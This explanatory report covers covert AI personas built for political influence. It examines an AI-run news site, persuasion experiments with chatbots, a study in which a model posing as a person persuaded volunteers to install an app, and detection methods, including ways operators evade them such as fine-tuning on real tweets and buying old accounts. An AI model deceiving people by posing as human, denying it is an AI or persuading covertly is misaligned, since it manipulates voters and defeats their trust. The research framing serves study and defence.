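Calvin sent a screenshot to Tyler Johnston, who investigated the site for Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Johnston leads the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has campaigned against OpenAI, and the article links the site to OpenAI's political allies, so he isn't a neutral observer. But his technical evidence is unusually easy to check because he found it in files that the site sent to every visitor's browser.

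Johnston couldn't find anybody called Michael Chen with a public connection to Acutus. The site had published 94 articles in under four months without bylines or named editors. Its code included a form for setting up a story, with one field for background for the AI to use and another for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. A button generated the draft, and other tools extracted quotations and reviewed the text.

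A commercial AI detector, Pangram, classified 69 per cent of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. Only three appeared to be entirely human-written. Johnston relies on Pangram's own claim that it hardly ever mistakes human writing for AI. The code is better evidence, because it stored suggested edits alongside a field called "aiOriginalText", a name that would make little sense if people had written the drafts.

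The site's records also include a rare measure of human supervision. In a typical article, the first and last problems flagged by the automated reviewer were resolved 44 seconds apart, and the article was published about 10 seconds later. The operators published 42 of the 94 articles while the reviewer's overall status was still "needs_revision". These times suggest that a person was mostly clicking through the flagged problems, though somebody may have read the drafts carefully before starting on the corrections.

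Having an employee review every message from a persona like Beth costs far more than generating the text with a budget model. An operator who limits review to a few clicks can avoid much of that expense but must accept an occasional embarrassing mistake. Acutus made one when it sent an interview request to someone who knew an investigator.

Most of the site was a content pipeline, like LKM Company's much larger network of fake news sites. Chen was closer to a persona, because he asked a particular person, Calvin, for an interview. If Calvin had accepted, a model might have generated the questions and then used his answers in the article. But Chen seems to have had little more than a name and a shared email address, whereas PeaceData's invented editors had matching social media profiles.

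Model Republic's headline says that "OpenAI's super PAC", a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, "appears to be funding" the site. Johnston points to links with Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm that he describes as central to OpenAI's political work. The funding allegation needs separate evidence, because code can show that a model drafted an article about a Tennessee bill but not who paid for it.

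## Experiments on persuasion by conversation

Code, leaked files and takedown reports can show that an operator built a persona like Beth, but not whether Maria would have voted differently without her. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning some people to a model that argues for a position and others to a model that chats about something unrelated, then comparing the two groups' opinions. Such experiments have shown since 2024 that talking with a model changes people's opinions. There is much less evidence on whether a model becomes more persuasive after months of acquaintance.

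### One conversation

In an influential early study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it to GPT-4, which then argued against their reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and hadn't recovered two months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind, which would move someone in the middle of a group past about a sixth of the other members. Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so the method doesn't depend on the conclusion being true.

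*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They could leave after two exchanges without losing pay, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. The most persuasive widely available model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with a control group.

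Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message from the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5. This is good evidence that a persona able to answer Maria's objections can be more persuasive than an account that only posts.

Candidates are a harder test because voters often have firm opinions about them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested conversations with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a real election. The American experiment had 2,306 participants (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump model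 moved more than two points towards him (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*). In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points.

Scientific American reported that the largest shift came in a smaller experiment, in which about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A hospital levy in Ohio is probably more like that measure than a presidential race, since few voters have spent years forming an opinion of the levy.

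These points measure support for a candidate, not votes. A Trump supporter who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris is still a Trump supporter. A shift of four points could therefore change far fewer than four votes in a hundred, depending on how many people were close to undecided.

### Facts, personal details and typing speed

Beth's supposed advantage is that she knows Maria. The experiments suggest that knowing a lot about hospitals would be more useful.

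Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the simple instruction: deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for long doorstep conversations, and moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which would matter more to an honest campaigner than to a covert one.

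Giving the model personal information about participants made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried several methods, using participants' initial opinions, their reasons for holding them and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) seems to contradict this. In the experiment, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received demographic information about the participant. When AI and human opponents weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. An earlier version with 820 people, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 without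 the information also did better than human opponents, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Those results compare each version of GPT-4 with people, not with the other version, so they don't show that personal information made the difference. GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent, but that estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 26 to 161 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 80 times as many participants and compared personalised models directly with unpersonalised ones, so the small effect they found is a better guide to what personalisation adds. Neither team tested details that a friend would pick up over two months, such as a mother's hip operation. Salvi and Gallotti also measured agreement just after the debate, so their result doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

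Models may persuade partly because they write a lot of text quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Ordinary people hired online moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters still lost after spending eight hours studying what the AI would have said in their place.

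The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its replies as short and slow as a human's. It normally answered in under a second, with an average of 294 words. When its replies were limited to about 55 words and delayed by about a minute and a half, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

A persona has to accept similar limits, because a tired nurse who answers Maria's message within a second, in 300 well-sourced words, will soon stop being believable. Beth would therefore lose the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but she would still be about twice as persuasive as the ordinary people in the experiment. Those people are probably a better guide to the staff of a troll farm than champion debaters are.

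Operators often want people to act rather than change their opinions, and conversation can achieve that too. The same team had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised an average of 15 pence more per person. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models got people to sign real British petitions while hiding that aim. Asking someone to sign a petition is closer to the requests covert operators have made, such as sharing an event or publishing an article, than a nine-minute argument about policy is.

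### How quickly the effect fades

An operator who persuades a voter in September needs the effect to last until the November election. Most of the experiments followed up with at least some participants, and most found that much of the effect had faded.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a model argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower university fees that American states charge their residents. Velez and colleagues ran a side test in which a chatbot gave people a favourable view of social media.

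| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the original effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues, university fees | Five weeks | 38% to 57%, depending on the measure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidates | More than a month | About a third |
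| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | About 14% |

In the last of these, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months.

Persuasion may last longer with conspiracy theories because a believer whose evidence has been refuted may not keep hearing new evidence for the theory, whereas a voter in the middle of a campaign keeps hearing from both sides. If so, persuasion about a hospital levy would be less durable.

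Because the persuasive effect fades, an operator has a reason to use a persistent persona. Beth could raise the subject again the week before the vote, while a stranger gets only one conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues say they didn't test the effect of repeated conversations, so it isn't clear whether Beth's second argument would restore the first one's effect, add to it or irritate Maria.

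### Models that pose as people

In most persuasion experiments, participants know they are talking to AI. Chen and colleagues tested whether this matters by having the same model introduce itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 on a five-point scale immediately after the conversation and 0.018 five weeks later. The sample was large enough that a difference of more than about a fifth of the total effect is unlikely. Claiming to be human seems to add little persuasive effect in a single conversation with a stranger, although it may determine whether Maria starts a friendship.

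Researchers at the University of Zurich tested invented personas on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where members state an opinion and ask others to argue them out of it. No one on the forum had consented. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

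Members of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers reported in a draft paper that AI comments won this award at three to six times the rate of human ones. They also wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. People had discussed sexual violence with an AI persona posing as a rape victim, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen, in a Bluesky post quoted by Retraction Watch. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit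 banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The university promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

That decision limits what anyone can conclude. The draft was anonymous and never peer-reviewed, and other researchers can't easily check which human comments were used for comparison. The reported advantage could be real. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, AI moved opinions about 2.7 times as much as ordinary people did, and a forum comment can be as long as its author likes. But an award shows what someone was willing to say in public shortly after reading a comment, on a forum for people who have volunteered to reconsider their views, not whether the new opinion lasted or affected a vote.

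The experiment also used invented biographies, but it tested only some aspects of a persona like Beth. People reviewed the comments before posting them, and the success rates are for individual comments rather than friendships. Still, the experiment suggests that an invented life story can go unchallenged among people who are used to arguing with strangers.

### A week of texting

The best-known experiment on trust in an AI that poses as a friend comes from research on fraud. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 22 volunteers to text two new acquaintances every day for a week. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was a member of university staff and the other was a language model with an invented biography, a memory of earlier conversations and replies timed at a human pace. Both followed plans that the researchers had adapted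 from romance scams, leaving out the romantic content.

The volunteers trusted the model more than the human partners and sent it most of their messages. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 per cent and the human partners 18 per cent. One volunteer briefly suspected that the model was an AI because its answers were so caring, then believed its denial.

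Memory failures did little damage. The model forgot one participant's name and introduced itself twice to another, but participants accepted an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today". An operator might therefore not need perfect records.

The percentages represent about ten and four people. Ten of the 32 volunteers who enrolled had dropped out. The researchers told everyone to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners had six hours of training and were doing this as part of their jobs, so they may have been less attentive than a professional scammer. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and people may have preferred one of them. The study is good evidence that a model can pass as a friendly acquaintance for a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a person.

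Installing an app is a small favour, like opening the diet survey that the Marcella Flores persona sent to an aerospace employee. Gressel and colleagues didn't test whether the volunteers would have taken political advice from their chat partners.

### Does memory make the friendship?

Two larger studies examined memory and repeated contact separately. In both, participants knew they were talking to AI.

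In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to the earlier conversations, some had information from a questionnaire, and some started afresh each day. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had any information about them.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model to make it warmer or colder, and 2,028 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal matters and others British policy.

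The warm versions made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, people who used them were six points sadder when conversations ended than people who used cold versions, and they rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend than to a tool. At the end of the month, 44 per cent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. But people also got used to the warmth. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement in the first session and four points higher in the twentieth, and participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. The warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one.

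Memory had little effect on most of these outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. They rated the AI only three points closer to a friend when it had memory.

For a persona like Beth, this suggests that regular contact may matter more than remembering everything. However, people expect a friend to remember things they would expect a chatbot to forget. Maria might not feel closer to Beth for remembering the operation, but she would notice if Beth asked in May why her mother was in hospital.

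Kirk and colleagues also found that after a month with a warm version, participants were about five points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious and has feelings. A single session had no detectable effect a month later. This is some of the only experimental evidence that long acquaintance can shift a belief that one conversation doesn't. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The belief was also about AI in general, and a model that talks about its emotions every day provides evidence, however misleading, that AI systems have them, whereas Beth's friendliness provides no evidence about hospital funding.

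### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

The experiment by Velez and colleagues, published in November 2026, comes closest to testing a slow political campaign. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 people, mainly through a survey of registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that followed secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly.

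| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the text about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hints. The one-point change in support was too small to distinguish from zero.

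Part of the explanation is that many people never received the message. The researchers chose basic income because it fits into conversations about work and money, and they later added economic news and suggested questions to give the assistant more chances to raise it. Even so, 40 per cent of the people with the secretly instructed assistant never saw it mention basic income.

Even among participants whom the assistant did argue with, the researchers estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

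Velez and colleagues also checked whether participants who trusted the assistant were easier to persuade. Those who had trusted it before the persuasion began moved 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others. This comparison is close to the question about Beth, and the difference is in the direction Schroeder and colleagues would expect from their theory of AI swarms. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and people who trust an assistant may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

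The hints also led participants to rate the secretly instructed assistant as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Beth has an advantage over an assistant because she is treated as a friend. People ask an assistant to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, so it seems faulty if it starts talking about basic income, whereas a nurse who complains about a hospital levy in a nurses' group is behaving normally. She can also argue at length when the subject comes up, which would make her situation more like the open conversation than the hints. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues paid their participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and Maria isn't paid to answer Beth.

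### Which way the experiments mislead

Paying people to take part almost certainly makes conversation look more persuasive than it would be in a covert campaign. Chen and colleagues ran Facebook and Instagram advertisements that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9 per cent) reached a second message. Survey participants also read attentively, as do the artificial voters in simulated campaigns, whereas the target of a covert campaign may read a persona's argument while cooking dinner.

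Single-session experiments could understate or overstate how persuasive a long-running persona would be. If trust accumulates, one conversation with a stranger understates what Beth could do after two months. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that text messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. But Kirk and colleagues' warm models lost appeal over time, and extra conversations did not change more minds in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Both results are reasons to expect less from each additional week.

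Telling participants that their partner is an AI seems to make little difference by itself, but telling them that it will try to persuade them may matter more. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, so they had a chance to prepare objections. Maria doesn't know this about Beth, so experiments of this kind may understate a covert persona's effect. But an experimenter's chatbot can argue from its first message and at any length. Beth has to wait for an opening, write like a person and stop before Maria becomes suspicious, and these constraints probably reduce her effect.

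Most published effects also come from questions that participants answered minutes after the conversation. For an operator who needs votes weeks later, the figures in the table on fading are more relevant than those immediate results.

The payment problem looks the most serious. The study of the Internet Research Agency's tweets avoided it, but measured exposure to posts rather than conversation. No published experiment combines a covert human persona, unpaid contact, several weeks of friendship and a measure of political opinion. The ethical reasons for this gap are obvious after the r/changemyview experiment.

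### How many votes?

The hypothetical levy campaign used invented rates to arrive at 300 changed votes. Experiments now give a rough range for one of them. The calculation is

votes changed = personas × people each contacts × share who keep talking × share whose vote changes

The low value for the share whose vote changes is one point, the effect of quiet persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The high value is about eight points. It assumes that the 21-point effect they found for an open argument fades over five weeks by the same proportion as support did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, from 13 points to 5.

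The share who keep talking for two months is mostly a guess. The low value assumes that about as many people start talking as answered the dollar advertisement, and that one in nine of them is still talking after two months. The high value assumes that one in five strangers replies to a personal message and that one in four of those keeps talking for two months. The low value for the number of personas is based on IntelEye's statement that only about a tenth of its accounts were operational.

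| Quantity | Low | High | Votes changed if only this quantity is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working personas | 85 | 850 | 119 |
| Strangers each persona contacts | 100 | 350 | 340 |
| Share still talking after two months | 0.1% | 5% | 24 |
| Share whose vote changes | 1% | 8% | 149 |
| **Votes changed** | **Fewer than one** | **1,190** | |

In the low case, the operator contacts 8,500 people, keeps eight or nine of them talking and probably changes nobody's vote. In the high case, it keeps almost 15,000 people talking and could decide a close local election. The high case is 14,000 times the low one, so any single confident estimate mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

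The share of strangers who keep talking matters most. If only one in a thousand stays in touch but everything else goes well, the campaign changes 24 votes. If friendship also made Beth three times as persuasive as the high case assumes, so that 24 per cent of the people she befriended changed their vote, the campaign would still change only 71. An unpersuasive campaign that kept 5 per cent of strangers talking would change 149.

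This ranking partly reflects the width of the ranges, and the range for this share is the widest because little research has measured it. Persuasion researchers usually pay people to stay in the conversation, and platforms don't publish how long strangers correspond with the fake accounts they remove. The share could also differ greatly between groups. For example, a lonely night-shift worker may welcome a new friend whom most people would ignore.

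The last share would be higher for an operator who wants a favour. If 46 per cent of Beth's friends did what she asked, as in Gressel and colleagues' experiment, the high case would produce about 6,800 shared links or introductions. If only one stranger in a thousand were still talking, the total would be about 137.

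## How well AI personas can be detected

The high estimate of 1,190 votes for the levy campaign assumes that 850 personas stay online for two months while each approaches 350 strangers. Whether they could last that long depends on how easily platforms, researchers and the strangers can recognise them as fake. Investigators can look for accounts that behave alike, machine-written text, an odd account history or something wrong in the conversation. Some of these methods perform very well in tests, but most tests used accounts much cruder than Beth's.

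### Accounts that act alike

People who don't know each other seldom share the same ten posts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, built a general detection method on this observation. It compares accounts with each other instead of judging each one alone:

1. The investigator picks a behaviour that independent people would rarely have in common, such as sharing the same posts, images or sequences of hashtags.
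2. The software turns each account into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per item. In the simplest version, the entry is 1 if the account shared the item and 0 if it didn't.
3. The software calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. A common measure is cosine similarity, which for these lists is the number of items the two accounts have in common divided by the square root of the product of their totals.
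4. Pairs that score above a threshold get a link, and the software discards the rest.
5. Each set of linked accounts is a cluster, which a person then inspects.

Suppose account A shares items 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B shares 1, 2, 3 and 5, and account C shares 1, 6, 7 and 8. A and B have three items in common, so their similarity is 3 / √(4 × 4), or 0.75. A and C have one item in common, as do B and C, so each of those pairs scores 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, A and B form a cluster that excludes C.

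If item 1 was the day's biggest news story, sharing it is weak evidence of coordination. The method can give popular items less weight. If item 1 had zero weight, A and B would score 0.67, and A and C would score zero.

Pacheco and colleagues applied this method to 11,669 Twitter accounts that had retweeted posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets and kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of links between accounts. This left two main groups, one spreading attacks on the organisation and the other defending it.

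A cluster of accounts that act alike isn't proof of deception. In data from the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day consisted of 404 accounts that posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president after gun deaths. Viral trends and memes also make genuine users act alike, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026).

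Language models make coordination harder to detect because they can word every post differently. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much harder in *TeleTwin*. They added invented channels with model-written posts to real messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day alongside posts that pushed a fictional claim. The researchers had created the campaigns themselves, so they knew which channels were involved.

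Each score below is the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the same post | 1 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Timing | Channels post within minutes of each other | 0.95 to 0.97 | Posts are hours apart | 0.42 to 0.54 |
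| Similar wording | Reworded claims about a named group | 0.86 to 0.93 | Only five channels | 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1 | One vague post a day | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Comparing meanings worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But the scores for the harder campaigns make the method look more accurate than it was. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In one of these campaigns, catching 80 per cent of the campaign's channels meant also flagging 16.6 per cent of the real ones. The detector wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but only 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same sources look coordinated even when they are not.

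Beth would be harder to find than any of these channels because she might mention the levy in public once a week, and most of what she writes to Maria is private. Pacheco and colleagues' method could use other items, such as the people an account contacts, which works well against accounts that all harass the same journalist. But an operator has no reason to send two personas to befriend Maria, so 850 personas might share no targets. Many would belong to the same Ohio nurses' groups, but so would many real nurses.

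A network's shared infrastructure is harder to disguise than its shared opinions. For example, hundreds of the Meliorator accounts had email addresses at the same two obscure domains. Platforms can also compare logins, devices and payments, which outside researchers normally can't see.

Outside researchers might instead test detectors on simulated platforms, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this too, and every detector failed. The ordinary channels in their simulation all ran on the same model, which made their posts about 40 times more alike than those of real channels, so the campaign no longer stood out. Inserting invented campaigns into real data therefore seems a better test. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also warn that real platforms could become more like the simulation as more genuine users write with AI.

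### Text that is too short to judge

Software now recognises AI writing very reliably in long documents. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents averaging 751 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written documents. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram flagged none.

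A message from Beth to Maria might be 40 words long. Many detectors give each token a score, for example for how predictable it was, and average the scores. An average of ten tokens varies much more than an average of 200, so more human texts stray across the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, express this as a formula. If a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are *n*₀ tokens long, then for texts of *n* tokens it flags

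1 − Φ(*z* √(*n* / *n*₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is the value that a normally distributed score exceeds with probability α. For a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, *z* is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root in the formula is one half, and the false alarm rate rises to 12.2 per cent. The formula assumes that the average score of human-written text is the same at every length. That was true of only one of the three detectors tested, Binoculars, which compares two language models' predictions for the same text.

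Janga and Zhan then tested Binoculars on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, along with text from two small open-weight models. The middle column of the table shows how much AI text it caught when they set a separate threshold for each text length, so that it flagged about 5 per cent of human texts. The last column shows how often it flags human texts if the 200-token threshold is used for every length.

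| Length in tokens | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

At 50 tokens, roughly the length of Beth's message, the detector misses almost four in five AI-written texts. Newer detectors such as Pangram would probably do better, but Janga and Zhan didn't test them.

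A persistent persona keeps producing text that detectors can analyse. By one estimate, one of the weaker detectors would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80 per cent of AI texts, and the persona Beth writes that much in 22 short messages. But many short messages are not equivalent to one long one, as an early case showed. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. When they joined each account's tweets together, a detector from OpenAI classified most of the results as human.

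Averaging a detector's scores for individual tweets distinguished fox8 accounts from human accounts fairly well. Yang and Menczer then tried this method on 1,986 random accounts, and it flagged 815 of them. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. The detector had given high scores to very short tweets, including "thank you" and "amen".

Detector performance also depends on which model wrote the text. According to *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), Binoculars scored 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4 on Reddit comments, but only 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.70 for GLM-5.2, both open-weight models. These scores are on the same scale as those for the Telegram detectors.

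Operators can also make AI-written tweets harder to detect by giving a model extra training on real tweets. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested this with several models, which wrote about subjects such as abortion and Brexit. The commercial detector GPTZero was right 94.5 per cent of the time on tweets from the standard GPT-4o, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, on tweets from the adapted version. Even when a detector was trained on examples from the exact model it was tested on, its accuracy fell from 99.9 to 71.6 per cent.

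Checking everything would also be expensive. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents, or nearly three cents each, to use GPT-6.1 Sol as a detector. That is almost 30 times what Beth's operator would pay to write a message with GPT-6 Luna. A short message would cost less to check than a long document, but a platform would probably still reserve the best detectors for accounts it already suspects.

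Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't identify personas, because many real people write with AI. A nurse from Manila who works in Dayton may use a chatbot to correct her English, and the detector would flag her posts as well as an AI persona's posts.

### Whether people can tell

Most people do little better than chance at telling whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written a self-description and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Dawkins and colleagues showed tweets to 250 people, who were right 61 per cent of the time when the AI was standard GPT-4o and 54 per cent when it was an adapted version.

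The errors tend to favour a persona like Beth. Unlike Maria, the participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) were looking for AI. They still correctly identified only 43.0 per cent of AI-altered posts, compared with 67.3 per cent of human ones, because they usually assumed that a person had written the post.

Some people are much better than others at detecting AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that regular users recognise AI-written articles accurately, but didn't test social media posts. AI may also be easier to detect in a conversation than from a single post. In one of the studies that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, accuracy at noticing an AI conversation partner was 85 per cent. But the volunteers in the week-long texting experiment on fraud, who had no reason to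 expect an AI, hardly ever suspected one.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer test on a purpose-built social network. Eighty bots, trained by trial and error to gain influence without triggering a bot detector, promoted four political messages for five days. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part, and they could earn a bonus for accurately reporting bots.

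La Gatta and colleagues scored participants' reports of suspected bots from 0 to 1, with high scores only for people who found most of the bots and rarely accused real users. Native English speakers scored 0.52 and others scored 0.15. People aged 35 and over scored 0.57, while younger participants scored 0.34. These groups were small, so the exact scores are uncertain, but even the better groups made many mistakes. Combining people's reports with the predictions of detection software worked better than either alone.

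### Account histories

Botometer, then a leading tool for recognising bots on Twitter, also identified almost none of the 1,140 fox8 accounts, although it weighed more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and contacts. Most of the accounts were over seven years old, had profile descriptions and mixed original posts with replies and retweets. Yang and Menczer found them only because the operator carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals of requests, which included the phrase "as an AI language model".

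Researchers have since reported much better results. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes software that combines information from an account's profile, activity and posts. It correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the fox8 accounts and the human accounts in the same dataset, and 97.5 per cent of accounts in BotSim-24, a dataset with simulated bots. Some older detectors did far worse on the simulated bots, including one that fell from 90 per cent on fox8 to 49 per cent.

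Those figures probably reflect the datasets more than how detectable AI personas are in general. When the researchers gave the software only the profile information, it did just as well on fox8 and slightly better on BotSim-24. Fox8 was a single network whose profiles often mentioned cryptocurrency, and the human accounts came from collections made years earlier, so the software may have learned only to recognise fox8. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends harder tests, in which detectors must distinguish bots from genuine users who post just as often, and must work on data newer than their training data.

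Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested detection based on facts that a language model can't rewrite, such as an account's age and number of followers. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, this method scored 0.977 on the same scale as before, compared with 0.830 for detection based on the text of posts and profiles. Rewriting the bots' tweets to look more human lowered the text score but didn't change the account-history score.

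However, the human accounts in that dataset were unusual. They dated from 2018 or earlier, and 46 per cent had a verified badge, which Twitter then gave mainly to well-known people and organisations. A real nurse with 90 followers and no badge might look more like one of the bots. Katyal also acknowledges that an operator can defeat checks on account age by maintaining an account for years. Other operators buy old accounts, as IntelEye did.

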